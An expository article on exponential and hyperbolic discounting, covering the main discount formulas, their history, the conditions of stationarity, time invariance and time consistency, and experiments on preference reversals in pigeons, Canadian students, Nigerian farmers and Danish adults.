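# Hyperbolic and exponential discounting, and whether discounted utility can represent preferences that reverse over time

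## Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

In economics and decision theory, discounting means giving an outcome less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year, and discounting represents how strong that preference is. Exponential discounting lowers the value of a delayed outcome by the same proportion in every unit of time, like compound interest run backwards. Hyperbolic discounting lowers it by a large proportion at first and by smaller proportions as the delay grows.

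Under exponential discounting, delaying two rewards by the same amount of time never changes which one a person prefers, but under hyperbolic discounting it can. For example, a hyperbolic discounter may choose $100 today over $110 next week but, asked on the same day, prefer $110 in eleven weeks to $100 in ten. Experimenters have found this pattern in people and pigeons, and theorists disagree about whether it is a mistake. Theorists have also asked when a formula that multiplies a weight for time by a value for the outcome can describe such preferences exactly.

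### Dated outcomes and the weight of time

In the simplest case, a person chooses between dated outcomes. A dated outcome (x, t) gives the person outcome x at date t and nothing at any other date. For example, it could be $110 in one week. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how good it is when it arrives, and a discount function D assigns each delay a weight, with D(0) = 1 for no delay. In discounted utility, the value of (x, t) is D(t)u(x), and the person prefers the option with the higher value.

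The philosopher Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), compares the discount function to an exchange rate that converts future currency into present currency. His example is Homer, who will give up one doughnut today only for two tomorrow. If each doughnut is worth as much to Homer as the last, his D(1) = 0.5.

Multiplying D by u makes the strong assumption that time and outcome contribute separately to value. If Homer halves the value of tomorrow's doughnuts, he must halve the value of everything else that arrives tomorrow. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) remark in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a survey of the field, that without this assumption one would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference".

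Impatience, the preference for getting a good thing sooner, makes the discount function D fall as the delay grows, but it does not determine how D falls. The discount rate describes this as the proportion of remaining value that a reward loses per unit of extra delay. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), defines it for continuous time as −D′(t)/D(t). If D drops from 0.50 to 0.49 over a week, the rate for that week is about 2 percent. In discrete time, a list of such rates, one for each period, can specify any discount function.

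The rate does not show why a person discounts. Frederick and his co-authors use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will happen and the expectation that one's tastes will change. They reserve "time preference" for preferring utility now over the same utility later. The discount functions below describe time discounting in this broad sense.

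### Four discount functions

The exponential discount function is D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.5 per week, the weights at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 weeks are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and each further week halves the weight again.

The hyperbolic function is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 0.25 per week, the weight is 0.8 after one week, 0.5 after four, 0.29 after ten and 0.07 after a year. The share of remaining value lost each week falls from a fifth in the first week to less than a fiftieth in the fifty-second.

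A more flexible version, the generalised hyperbola, is D(t) = (1 + αt)^(−β/α). The discount rate starts at β, and α controls how quickly it falls. Setting α and β both equal to k gives the simple hyperbola. As α approaches zero, the function approaches e^(−βt), which is exponential discounting at a constant rate β.

The quasi-hyperbolic function assigns weights of 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on to successive whole periods, starting with the present. The factor β, which is between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the β of the generalised hyperbola, reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion. From the first future period onwards, the weights decline at a constant rate. When β = 1, the function is exponential.

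| Form | Weight D(t) | Discount rate at delay t | Example, per week | Rate at the start | Rate after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^t | ln(1/δ) | δ = 0.8 | 22% | 22% |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | k/(1 + kt) | k = 0.25 | 25% | 7% |
| Generalised hyperbolic | (1 + αt)^(−β/α) | β/(1 + αt) | α = 1, β = 0.25 | 25% | 2% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1, βδ, βδ², … | ln(1/βδ) in the first period, then ln(1/δ) | β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 23% | 1% |

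### $100, or $110 a week later

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter has k = 0.25 per week and linear utility, meaning that every extra dollar is worth as much as the one before. Given a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week, this person takes the $100, because it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.25 = 88. If both rewards are delayed by ten more weeks, the $100 is worth 100/3.5 = 28.6 and the $110 is worth 110/3.75 = 29.3, so the person prefers the $110. The preference switches when the nearer reward is six weeks away, where both are worth exactly 40.

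The person values money the same way in both choices, and the extra wait is one week in both, but the discount for that week differs. The person prefers to wait for the $110 only if the extra week reduces its value by less than about 9 percent, since 100 is about 91 percent of 110. The week reduces the value by 20 percent if it starts today and by less than 7 percent if it starts in ten weeks.

No exponential discounter can have this pair of preferences, whatever δ may be and however the person values money:

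- Preferring $100 now to $110 in a week requires u(100) > δu(110).
- Preferring $110 in eleven weeks to $100 in ten requires δ¹¹u(110) > δ¹⁰u(100), and dividing by δ¹⁰ leaves δu(110) > u(100).

The two inequalities contradict each other. The common delay multiplies both sides by the same factor, so it cancels. Exponential discounting therefore always satisfies stationarity, the condition that postponing both options equally does not change the preference between them. The switch under hyperbolic discounting does not depend on linear utility either. If utility is the square root of the amount, the extra $10 matters less and the switch still occurs, but at about sixteen and a half weeks instead of six.

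The numbers 28.6 and 29.3 are discounted utilities, each calculated by multiplying a weight for the delay by a value for the money. Discounted utility can therefore represent a preference that reverses in this way, though not with a constant discount rate.

Callender applies a cruder discount function to the same two sums. It halves the value of anything that is not immediate and discounts no further, which makes it the quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. If the $100 is available today, it is valued at 100 and the $110 at 55, so the discounter prefers the $100. If both sums are delayed by a week, they are valued at 50 and 55, so the discounter prefers the $110. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter's preference can change only when the nearer reward stops being immediate. Quasi-hyperbolic weights rank two future rewards the same way exponential weights do, whereas a hyperbolic discounter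 can prefer one reward when the pair is three weeks away and the other when it is ten weeks away.

### Where the formulas came from

Paul Samuelson wrote down the exponential formula in 1937 as part of a method for measuring utility, according to Fievet (2021), *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He wanted a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful, but ordinary market choices reveal only which bundle of goods a person ranks higher. He therefore imagined someone spreading a sum of money over time, so that he could infer the utility function from the pattern of spending. This required an assumption about how the person weighs later dates, and he chose a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He thought it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that anyone maximises the resulting sum of discounted utilities, and he disavowed any connection between his kind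 of utility and questions of welfare.

Economists adopted the formula anyway. Earlier writers had described many motives that affect how much people care about the future. In 1834, John Rae discussed the uncertainty of life, the excitement of immediate pleasure, self-restraint and the wish to leave an inheritance. Samuelson's formula replaced all these motives with one number, and Frederick and colleagues attributed its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. Its standing rose further when Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from axioms in 1960, although he did not claim that it described how people choose or how they should choose.

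Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, let the weight on a future date depend on its distance from the present. He showed that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan as time passes will confirm it only if the discount function is exponential, which he called the "harmony case". Callender traces the exponential form's reputation as the rational one to this theorem, since Samuelson had given no argument for it beyond convenience. Strotz himself supposed that most people are "born" with a function that overvalues nearby satisfactions, and that upbringing and social pressure then teach them to plan as if their discount rate were constant.

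He drew such a curve but gave no formula for it. The formula came out of experiments on animals. Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys that delivered grain at different average rates, and found that the birds divided their pecks in proportion to the grain each key delivered, a regularity psychologists call the matching law. Ainslie (1975) recounts in *Specious Reward* that when a delay separated the successful peck from the grain, relative pecking was inversely proportional to the delay. Ainslie was trying to explain impulsive behaviour, and he extended the idea from streams of food to single choices between a small early reward and a larger late one. If the value of one reward is also inversely proportional to its delay, the discount curve is a hyperbola.

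Strict inverse proportion, D(t) = 1/t, makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. James Mazur's 1987 version, 1/(1 + kt), avoids this by adding 1 to the denominator, and is now the form psychologists use most. Loewenstein and Prelec proposed the generalised hyperbola in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (1992) to account for several departures from the standard model. *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2005) corrects errors in their derivation and derives the same formula more briefly.

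Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic weights in 1968 to model generations that care about their descendants but care more about themselves. Laibson applied the same weights to one person at successive dates to study why people put savings where they cannot easily reach them. He preferred them to a true hyperbola because they reproduce its main feature, a high discount rate over short delays and a low one over long delays, while keeping the mathematics nearly as easy as in the exponential case.

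Ainslie thinks economists gave up too much for the convenience of the quasi-hyperbolic function. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012), he argues that the useful part of a hyperbola is its high tail, the weight it leaves on distant rewards, because this gives a person a motive to resist a temptation while fully aware of it. The quasi-hyperbolic function has the early drop but no such tail, because its discount rate is constant after the first period.

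### Steep discounting and falling rates

The steepness of a discount function is easily confused with its shape. Steepness is how much value a delay takes away, and shape is whether the discount rate stays constant or falls. People who take the $100 today may be discounting steeply, at a falling rate, or both, and we can't tell which from a single choice.

For Callender's exponential discounter, rewards lose half their value with each week of delay. Offered $100 now or $110 in a week, this person values the $110 at $55 and takes the $100. If both rewards are a week further off, the values are $50 and $27.50 and the choice is the same, as it would be if both were fifty years off. This is extreme impatience without any reversal. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.001 per week, a reward ten years away keeps about two thirds of its value, and this person waits for the $110 at every distance.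 The discount rate still falls with delay, but with rewards a week apart it causes a reversal only when the two amounts are nearly equal. Offered $100 now or $100.05 in a week, this person takes the $100, and would switch to the $100.05 only if the $100 were more than 1,000 weeks away.

With linear utility, the hyperbolic discounter in the running example switches from $100 to $110 when the nearer reward is 10 − 1/k weeks away. That is six weeks for k = 0.25 and nine weeks for k = 1. For k below 0.1 the value is negative, so the person prefers the $110 even when the $100 is available immediately. However large k is, the switch comes at less than ten weeks. Any hyperbolic discounter will therefore choose to wait for the $110 once both rewards are at least ten weeks away, whereas a steep exponential discounter never will.

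One cannot always say which of two people is more patient, because their discount curves can cross. Laibson compares an exponential curve with δ = 0.97 to a quasi-hyperbolic one with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. After one period the exponential discounter keeps 97 percent of a reward's value and the quasi-hyperbolic discounter only 59 percent. The curves cross at about the twenty-fifth period, after which the quasi-hyperbolic discounter gives rewards more weight. Strotz reports a similar remark from a colleague, that his inconsistent spendthrift might behave more conservatively than someone who plans consistently but discounts more heavily.

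Steepness also depends on how one measures utility. As Fievet notes, Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that many different discount rates fit the same preferences over dated outcomes, provided the utility function changes to match. For example, when utilities are positive, squaring δ^t u(x) gives (δ²)^t u(x)², which ranks every pair of dated outcomes the same way but has twice the discount rate. Squaring the hyperbolic formula also doubles the rate at every delay. Squaring leaves a constant rate constant and a falling rate falling, so choices between dated outcomes can show whether a person's discount rate is constant or falling even when they don't determine how high it is.

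## What it means for a preference to reverse over time

The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 per week prefers $100 today to $110 next week and, on the same day, prefers $110 in eleven weeks to $100 in ten. This is a static reversal, in which the ranking flips when both rewards are further away but the time of choice stays the same. Callender objects to the word "reversal" because the person has not changed any preference. The two preferences concern different pairs of rewards, and the person can hold both at once.

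In a dynamic reversal, a person's preference between two rewards changes as time passes, while the dates of the rewards stay fixed. Suppose someone promises this person a choice between $100 in week 10 and $110 in week 11. In week 0 the person plans to wait for the $110. If the person continues to discount each reward by its remaining delay, they value the two equally in week 4, when the $100 is six weeks away. After that they prefer the $100, and they take it in week 10.

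Strotz's question about plans concerned dynamic reversals, but the answers given in week 0 show only a static reversal. Inferring a dynamic reversal from a static one requires an assumption about how the person in week 10 resembles the person in week 0.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015) makes that assumption explicit in *Time Consistency* by separating three conditions. Let (x, t) and (y, t′) be two dated outcomes, s the moment of choice, and h any length of time. Each condition requires that if a person is indifferent between (x, t) and (y, t′) at moment s, the indifference survives a shift by h.

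| Condition | What shifts by h | What must also hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Both dates | At moment s, (x, t + h) ~ (y, t′ + h) |
| Time invariance | Both dates and the moment of choice | At moment s + h, (x, t + h) ~ (y, t′ + h) |
| Time consistency | The moment of choice | At moment s + h, (x, t) ~ (y, t′) |

Each condition also holds in reverse, so indifference after the shift implies indifference before it. For time consistency, s + h must be no later than either reward's date, since nobody can choose a reward whose date has passed. If more money and earlier money are better, the conditions extend from indifference to strict preference.

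Stationarity rules out static reversals, and time consistency rules out dynamic ones. Time invariance means that preferences depend on how long after the choice a reward arrives, not on the calendar date itself. Halevy borrows the phrase "stopwatch time" for this idea, as if the person started a stopwatch at each moment of choice and judged a reward by the reading when the reward arrives.

Any two of the conditions imply the third, because shifting the dates and then the moment of choice is the same as shifting both at once. Each case below starts with (x, t) ~ (y, t′) at moment s.

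- **Stationarity and time consistency imply time invariance.** By stationarity, (x, t + h) ~ (y, t′ + h) at moment s. By time consistency, the same indifference holds at moment s + h.
- **Time invariance and time consistency imply stationarity.** By time invariance, (x, t + h) ~ (y, t′ + h) at moment s + h. By time consistency, it holds at moment s as well.
- **Time invariance and stationarity imply time consistency.** By time invariance, (x, t + h) ~ (y, t′ + h) at moment s + h. Stationarity at that moment allows us to subtract h from both dates, which leaves (x, t) ~ (y, t′).

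The proof uses no utility function and no discount function, so it applies to people whose preferences no discounting formula describes.

Three questions apply the conditions to the $100 and the $110:

1. In week 0, do you want $100 now or $110 in week 1?
2. In week 0, do you want $100 in week 10 or $110 in week 11?
3. In week 10, do you want $100 now or $110 in week 11?

Stationarity requires the same choice in questions 1 and 2, time invariance in 1 and 3, and time consistency in 2 and 3. Here are the answers of four people, all with linear utility.

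| How the person discounts | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 5% of value per week, always | $110 | $110 | $110 | All three |
| By delay, 1/(1 + 0.25 × delay) | $100 | $110 | $100 | Time invariance only |
| Loses 5% per week until week 8, and from then on chooses as if losing 20% | $110 | $110 | $100 | Stationarity only |
| By calendar date, with the weights described below | $100 | $110 | $110 | Time consistency only |

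The person in the third row discounts exponentially at every moment, so their answers to static questions never look unusual. Their preferences reverse because their discount rate changes. A shortage of cash could cause this change, and Halevy, who found all four patterns among first-year students, thinks such shortages explain some of the students' answers.

The second and fourth people give the same answers to questions 1 and 2, so an experiment with only those questions cannot distinguish a person who will abandon the plan to wait from one who will keep it. Researchers who infer from a static reversal that a person will abandon the plan are assuming time invariance, usually without saying so, as Halevy remarks.

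Time invariance can fail even when a person's basic tastes stay the same. The philosopher Schwarz gives an example in *Time consistency and stationarity*. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but not two days running. You had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow and will have a glass in nine days. You now prefer to have wine today but not in ten days. When that day comes you will still want none, so you are time consistent. But you violate stationarity, and you also violate time invariance, because today you want wine on the day itself and ten days later you don't.

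In this example, the value of a glass depends on what you drink on the days around it. The strict definition of a dated outcome excludes such cases, since the person gets nothing at any other date. Schwarz replies that under this definition the conditions apply to almost no real choice. This reply matters more for experiments than for the proof. Real people always receive other things at other dates, so a change in their answers between week 0 and week 10 may reflect those things rather than how they discount.

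### Why consistent discounting by delay is exponential

The result usually credited to Strotz follows from time consistency if we assume that the weight on a reward depends only on its delay. The value of (x, t) at moment s is then D(t − s)u(x). This formula assumes time invariance, because D is the same function at every moment.

Take any two delays a and b, and an outcome y with positive utility.

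1. Find an outcome x that is exactly as good immediately as y is after a delay of b. This means that u(x) = D(b)u(y).
2. At moment a, compare x at date a with y at date a + b. The delays are 0 and b, so by step 1 the person is indifferent.
3. By time consistency, the person is also indifferent at moment 0. The delays are then a and a + b, so D(a)u(x) = D(a + b)u(y).
4. Replace u(x) by D(b)u(y) and divide by u(y). The result is D(a + b) = D(a)D(b).

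If D falls as the delay grows, only exponential functions have this property. If δ = D(1), then D(2) = D(1)D(1) = δ², D(3) = δ³, and so on for every whole number. Similarly, D(½)D(½) = δ, so D(½) = δ^½, and the same reasoning gives D(t) = δ^t for every fraction t. Any other delay t lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and since D is decreasing, D(t) must also be δ^t.

The hyperbola fails the test because (1 + ka)(1 + kb) exceeds 1 + k(a + b) by k²ab, so D(a)D(b) is less than D(a + b). With k = 0.25 per week, D(10)D(1) is 0.229, whereas D(11) is 0.267. This difference allows preferences to reverse. If two rewards are a week apart and the sooner one is worth between 80 percent (D(1)) and 93 percent (D(11)/D(10)) of the later one, a person prefers the sooner reward when it is available immediately, but the later one when both are put off by ten weeks. Rewards of $100 and $110 fall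 in this range, since $100 is 91 percent of $110.

Strotz reached the same conclusion by considering a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. In the best plan, a little extra consumption adds the same discounted utility at every date, so undiscounted marginal utility must rise along the plan at the same rate as the discount function falls. For consumption at date t, a plan made at moment 0 uses the discount rate for delay t, and a plan made at a later moment τ uses the rate for the shorter delay t − τ. The same plan can be best at both moments only if the two rates are equal, and if they are equal for every τ, the rate is constant.

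*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) proves, for dated rewards, that if a person's preferences violate stationarity only slightly, some exponential function is close to the person's discount function. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that an agent who repeatedly changes plans loses little, judged by the agent's original discount weights, if those weights change little from one moment to the next.

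### The step that needs many outcomes

Step 1 of the derivation turns an indifference into an equation, so it requires an outcome x that makes the person exactly indifferent. Such an x always exists if the outcomes are all amounts of money from zero up and utility varies continuously with the amount, but it may not exist if the only prizes are, for example, a pen, a book and a bicycle.

Without an exact tie, time consistency yields only inequalities. For each available pair, the ratio u(x)/u(y) must lie on the same side of D(b) and D(a + b)/D(a), the shares of value that remain after a wait of b that starts now and one that starts after a. If utilities fill an interval from zero upwards, the ratio can take any value between 0 and 1, so the two shares must be equal, since otherwise some ratio would fall between them. With a short list of prizes, the shares can differ without any available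 ratio falling between them. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this problem by allowing every reward from 0 to 1, and their proof picks two rewards in exactly the proportion that produces a tie.

*Hyperbolic Discounting can represent Consistent Preferences* (Dimitri, 2005) considers a person with the discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + t) who can have a smaller payoff in period 1 or a larger one in period 2. In period 0, the person prefers to wait for the larger payoff if the smaller is worth less than two thirds of it, but in period 1 only if the smaller is worth less than half. The preference therefore reverses if the ratio of the smaller payoff to the larger is between one half and two thirds. For every other ratio, the hyperbolic discounter is consistent. If the payoffs arrive in the last two periods of a longer horizon, a wider range of ratios produces a reversal. With ten periods after the present,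 the range is from one half to ten elevenths.

Dimitri's title claims more than this establishes. The hyperbolic discounter is consistent about some pairs of payoffs on some dates, and Dimitri grants that only exponential discounting guarantees consistency for every payoff ratio. A hyperbolic discounter whose preferences never reverse on one schedule can also reverse them on another. A person with k = 0.05 per week who chooses between $100 and $110 a week later always waits for the $110. If the $110 comes three weeks later, the same person takes an immediate $100, since the $110 is worth only $95.65, but prefers the $110 once the $100 is more than ten weeks away. If there is only one prize, no choice of dates can produce a reversal, because the person always wants it sooner.

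Even with unlimited dates, a person choosing between only two prizes can avoid reversals without D being exponential. Suppose D falls in a straight line from 1 to ½ over the first ten weeks, in a straight line from ½ to ¼ over the next ten, and so on, halving every ten weeks. If the prizes have utilities 1 and 2, the person waits for the better one whenever the extra wait is shorter than ten weeks, however far off both prizes are, and so never reverses. But D is not exponential, because D(10) is 0.5 and D(5)² is 0.5625. An exponential function that halves every ten weeks ranks all these options the same way, so the choices don't determine D.

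A third prize with utility 1.5 breaks the pattern. The person would wait four weeks for the best prize rather than take the third prize now, since 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is more than 1.5. If both prizes are five weeks further off, the third is worth 1.125 and the best is worth 1.1, so the person chooses the third, which comes sooner.

### Discounting by calendar date

Summaries of Strotz's result often leave out the assumption that weights depend on delay alone. For example, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a paper on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, describes exponential discounting as the only temporally consistent form. That is true of discount functions that restart at every moment of choice, but weights don't have to depend on delay alone.

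Suppose each calendar date t has a positive weight A(t), and at moment s a person gives a reward at date t the weight A(t)/A(s). To choose between (x, t) and (y, t′), the person compares A(t)u(x)/A(s) with A(t′)u(y)/A(s). The moment of choice appears only in A(s), which divides both sides and cancels, so the ranking is the same at every moment, whatever the function A.

The fourth person in the table above has A(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k = 0.25 per week. In week 0, A(0) = 1, so this person's weights are those of the ordinary hyperbolic discounter, and the two give the same answers to questions 1 and 2. In week 10, the weight on week 11 is A(11)/A(10) ≈ 0.93, so the $110 is worth $102.67 and the person waits as planned.

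The same weights can be written in terms of the delay, t − s. At moment s, the weight on date t is 1/(1 + k′(t − s)), where k′ = k/(1 + ks). The person is thus a hyperbolic discounter at every moment, but k′ falls from 0.25 in week 0 to 0.07 in week 10. Time invariance fails because the person always measures time from week 0, so a one-week wait reduces a reward's value less in week 10 than it did in week 0.

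Week 0 may have this special role because, as Halevy suggests, people doubt that promised rewards will arrive, and this doubt can ease as time passes without a default. Models of survival risk can also yield weights of this form. A similar pattern can arise in groups. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) studies people who each discount exponentially but at different rates. Suppose a couple give each other equal weight in period 0, and one partner has δ = 0.5 and the other δ = 0.9. Their joint weight is 0.7 on period 1 and 0.53 on period 2, so their joint discount rate falls. If they returned to equal weights in period 1, they would again discount the next period by a factor of 0.7, and might overturn their plan. Alcalá's rule multiplies each partner's weight by that partner's δ and rescales the weights to add up to one. In period 1 the impatient partner then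 has 36 percent of the weight, and the joint factor is 0.53/0.7 = 0.757, which matches the original plan.

Drouhin argued in *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (2009) that Strotz's result had been read too broadly. Drouhin then proved in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (2017) that a weight depending on both the date of choice and the date of consumption is time consistent exactly when it is a function of the first date multiplied by a function of the second. H. Stuart Burness had proved this in 1976, but the proof received little notice. In Drouhin's example, the weight is the date of choice divided by the date of consumption. If we measure dates by age, a 20-year-old gives age 40 a weight of 0.5 and age 50 a weight of 0.4. At 30, the weights are 0.75 and 0.6. Both have risen, but age 40 still counts 1.25 times as much as age 50.

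Lattimore and Hutter prove the counterpart for agents that add up rewards over separate time steps. They show that discounting is time consistent if and only if the weights an agent gives future rewards at each step are proportional to the weights it gave those rewards at the first step. Their examples include two agents that weight rewards equally within a certain period and ignore later ones. For the first agent, the period is always the current step and the next. Offered a reward that grows with every step it waits, this agent always plans to collect at the next step, then postpones again, and never gets anything. For the second agent, the period is every step before a fixed date. Offered the same reward, it waits until the last step before that date and collects.

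Strotz distinguished dates from delays. He wrote that the weight a person gives to drinking champagne on 26 September may depend on how far away that day is or on its being their birthday, and that the weight changes as the day approaches only in the first case. His formula let the utility of consumption vary with the calendar date and required an exponential function only for the part that depends on delay. Calendar-date discounting fits this formula because A(t)u(x) equals δ^t multiplied by A(t)u(x)/δ^t, and the second factor is a utility that varies with the date. Drouhin therefore calls the exponential term in Strotz's general formula a mathematical artefact, which later writers remembered while forgetting the utility that came with it.

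Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrates the difference between discounting by date and discounting by delay with a parent planning in 2008 for an eight-year-old daughter. The parent discounts her consumption at 10 percent a year until 2015 and at 5 percent from then until 2025, expecting her to grow more patient. In 2014 the parent still applies 5 percent to the year from 2015 to 2016, so does not change the plan. If the parent instead always applied 10 percent to the next seven years, the rate for that year would have doubled by 2014 and the plan might change. Rasmusen concludes that hyperbolic discounting has to do with delays and not with the shape of a curve, and he calls all discounting by date exponential, though most authors reserve that word for a constant rate. Under either definition, he is right that a person's discount weights at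 one moment, even if they form a perfect hyperbola, do not show whether that person's preferences will later reverse.

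## Experiments on choices between sooner and later rewards

A person who discounts by the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) should show both static and dynamic reversals. Psychologists first looked for such reversals in pigeons, which will make the same choice hundreds of times for real food.

### Pigeons

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported in 1972 that pigeons usually chose two seconds of immediate access to grain over four seconds of access after a four-second delay. They then gave the birds an earlier choice between two keys. After a wait of equal length, the first key led to the same pair of options and the second led to the larger reward only. The birds pecked the first key and then took the immediate grain when the wait was short, but they pecked the second key when it was long.

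In a 1974 experiment by Ainslie, ten pigeons got a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key and a larger amount later if they did not. Most pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a key earlier in the trial that prevented the first key from becoming available, and three of the ten birds consistently pecked this earlier key. These birds prevented a choice they would have made seconds later, so their preference reversed within a single trial.

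Reversals of this kind rule out a constant rate, but many falling rates could produce them. James Mazur's 1987 experiment was a closer test of the hyperbola. He let pigeons choose between two seconds of grain after a fixed delay d and six seconds of grain after an adjustable delay e, and he changed e until the birds chose both equally often. If the larger reward is worth m times the smaller, the two formulas predict different delays at this point:

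- Exponential discounting gives e = d + a constant, so one more second of delay to the small reward adds one second to e.
- Hyperbolic discounting gives e = md + (m − 1)/k, so one more second adds m seconds to e.

Mazur found that e rose roughly linearly with d, by more than one second for each second added, as the hyperbola predicts. It is doubtful how far this result applies to people, since the pigeons learned by repetition and waited only seconds. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, calls the connection to human behaviour "rather tenuous", because an animal does not understand a choice as a person does.

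### Questions put to people once

In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won money in a lottery and to name the later sum that would be just as good. Frederick and colleagues report that the median answers for $15 now were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. The implied discount rates are 345, 120 and 19 percent a year. Someone who discounts exponentially and finds $20 after a month as good as $15 now would need about $474 after a year.

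The simple hyperbola also fits the answers badly. With linear utility, the one-month answer implies k = 4 per year, and a person with that k would ask for $615 after ten years. Thaler's data are evidence that the discount rate falls as the wait gets longer, and that it falls faster than 1/(1 + kt) allows.

Every wait in Thaler's question began immediately, so he did not test whether people treat the same wait differently when it starts later. Ainslie and Haslam tested this in a 1992 study that Rubinstein quotes. Most of their subjects preferred a $100 certified cheque now to a $200 cheque they could cash in two years. The same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. This is a static reversal, and a hyperbolic discounter with linear utility shows it for any k above 0.5 per year.

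Ainslie and Haslam could not tell from these answers whether anyone would change their mind. To observe a dynamic reversal, they would have had to return six years later and offer the same people the same two cheques. An experimenter who asks everything in one session can infer a dynamic reversal only by assuming time invariance, which they cannot test in that session.

### The same people asked again

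Halevy ran the experiment in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, which students attended anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra trouble. On each line of a list, students chose between $100 immediately and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later. The line at which a student switched to the later sum showed how much extra money the student required to wait a week. In another list, the $100 came in week 4 and the other sum in week 5. In week 4, the students chose between those two payments again, without seeing their earlier answers. Halevy also used matching lists with $10, and paid some students according to one randomly drawn choice from the $100 lists and the rest according to one from the $10 lists.

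In the main experiment, 117 students gave usable answers. Their average price for waiting a week was $3.68 when the $100 was immediate in week 0, $4.21 when they decided in advance about weeks 4 and 5, and $4.92 when they decided again in week 4. A hyperbolic discounter should set the lowest of the three prices when deciding in advance, but the students' average price was lowest in week 0.

Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, tested the three conditions with 240 adults from farming households in rural Nigeria. Each person divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. A voucher was worth 200 naira at the later date and between 100 and 200 at the sooner one, and ten vouchers at full value were worth about three days' pay. People first divided vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and between two and three months from now.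 Two months later, the interviewers came back unannounced, showed each person the division they had chosen for the dates that were now close, and let them change it.

About 44 percent changed their choice. The table sorts people in both studies by the conditions their answers met. The second Canadian column covers a repeat of the experiment with 59 students. In the repeat, the gap was five weeks and Halevy did not tell students beforehand that they would choose again.

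| Conditions met | Canada, 117 students | Canada, 59 students | Nigeria, 240 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither stationarity nor time consistency | 31% | 37% | 24% |

Hyperbolic discounters belong in the bottom row, but most people in that row did not behave like them. A hyperbolic discounter gives the same answer about an immediate $100 in week 0 and in week 4, and a more patient answer when asked in advance. Three of the 117 students did this, as did 5 of the 59. A one-dollar slip can move a student to another row, so Halevy also repeated the sorting with answers a dollar apart treated as equal. This raised the share that met all three conditions in the main experiment to 48 percent, but the number with the hyperbolic pattern stayed at three. Of the 61 students who were time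 inconsistent on the strict count, 37 became less patient than they had planned and 24 became more patient, a split not significantly different from even.

In their week 0 answers, 25 of the 117 students looked like exponential discounters, but they changed their minds in week 4. Another 15 violated stationarity in week 0 but kept to their plans. An experimenter who assumed that static and dynamic reversals always occur together would have misclassified about a third of the students.

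Many of the changes had to do with cash. In week 0, week 4 or both, 25 students turned down even $110 a week later to get $100 immediately, and only four of them were time invariant. In Nigeria, Janssens and colleagues had weekly data on household finances and could test the link with cash directly. The experiment ran between planting and harvest, and average household wealth fell by about a sixth between the two visits. Among people who had little access to credit and had lost more than 80 percent of their wealth, 47 percent showed no static reversal in the hyperbolic direction at the first visit but moved vouchers to the sooner date at the second, compared with 18 percent of everyone else. More people violated time invariance than either of the other conditions, and only 10 percent reversed both statically and dynamically in the hyperbolic direction.

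The soonest payment in the Nigerian experiment came a day after the choice, so the design could not have detected present bias in people who are impatient only for immediate rewards.

Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, found little support for hyperbolic discounting among Danish adults. They recruited 413 people from a random sample of the national register in 2009 and questioned 182 of them again in 2010, with stakes of 1,500 or 3,000 kroner. They fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function, in which β = 1 means no special weight on the present. They estimated β at 1.002 and the yearly discount rate at 10.9 percent for 2009, and 0.989 and 7.5 percent for 2010. They could not reject constant discounting in 2009, but they rejected both time invariance and time consistency.

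Suppose someone with these average values and linear utility can earn 9.5 percent by waiting from 2010 to 2011. In 2009 this person plans to take the money in 2010, but in 2010 they decide to wait. This reversal is towards patience, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's reversals are towards impatience.

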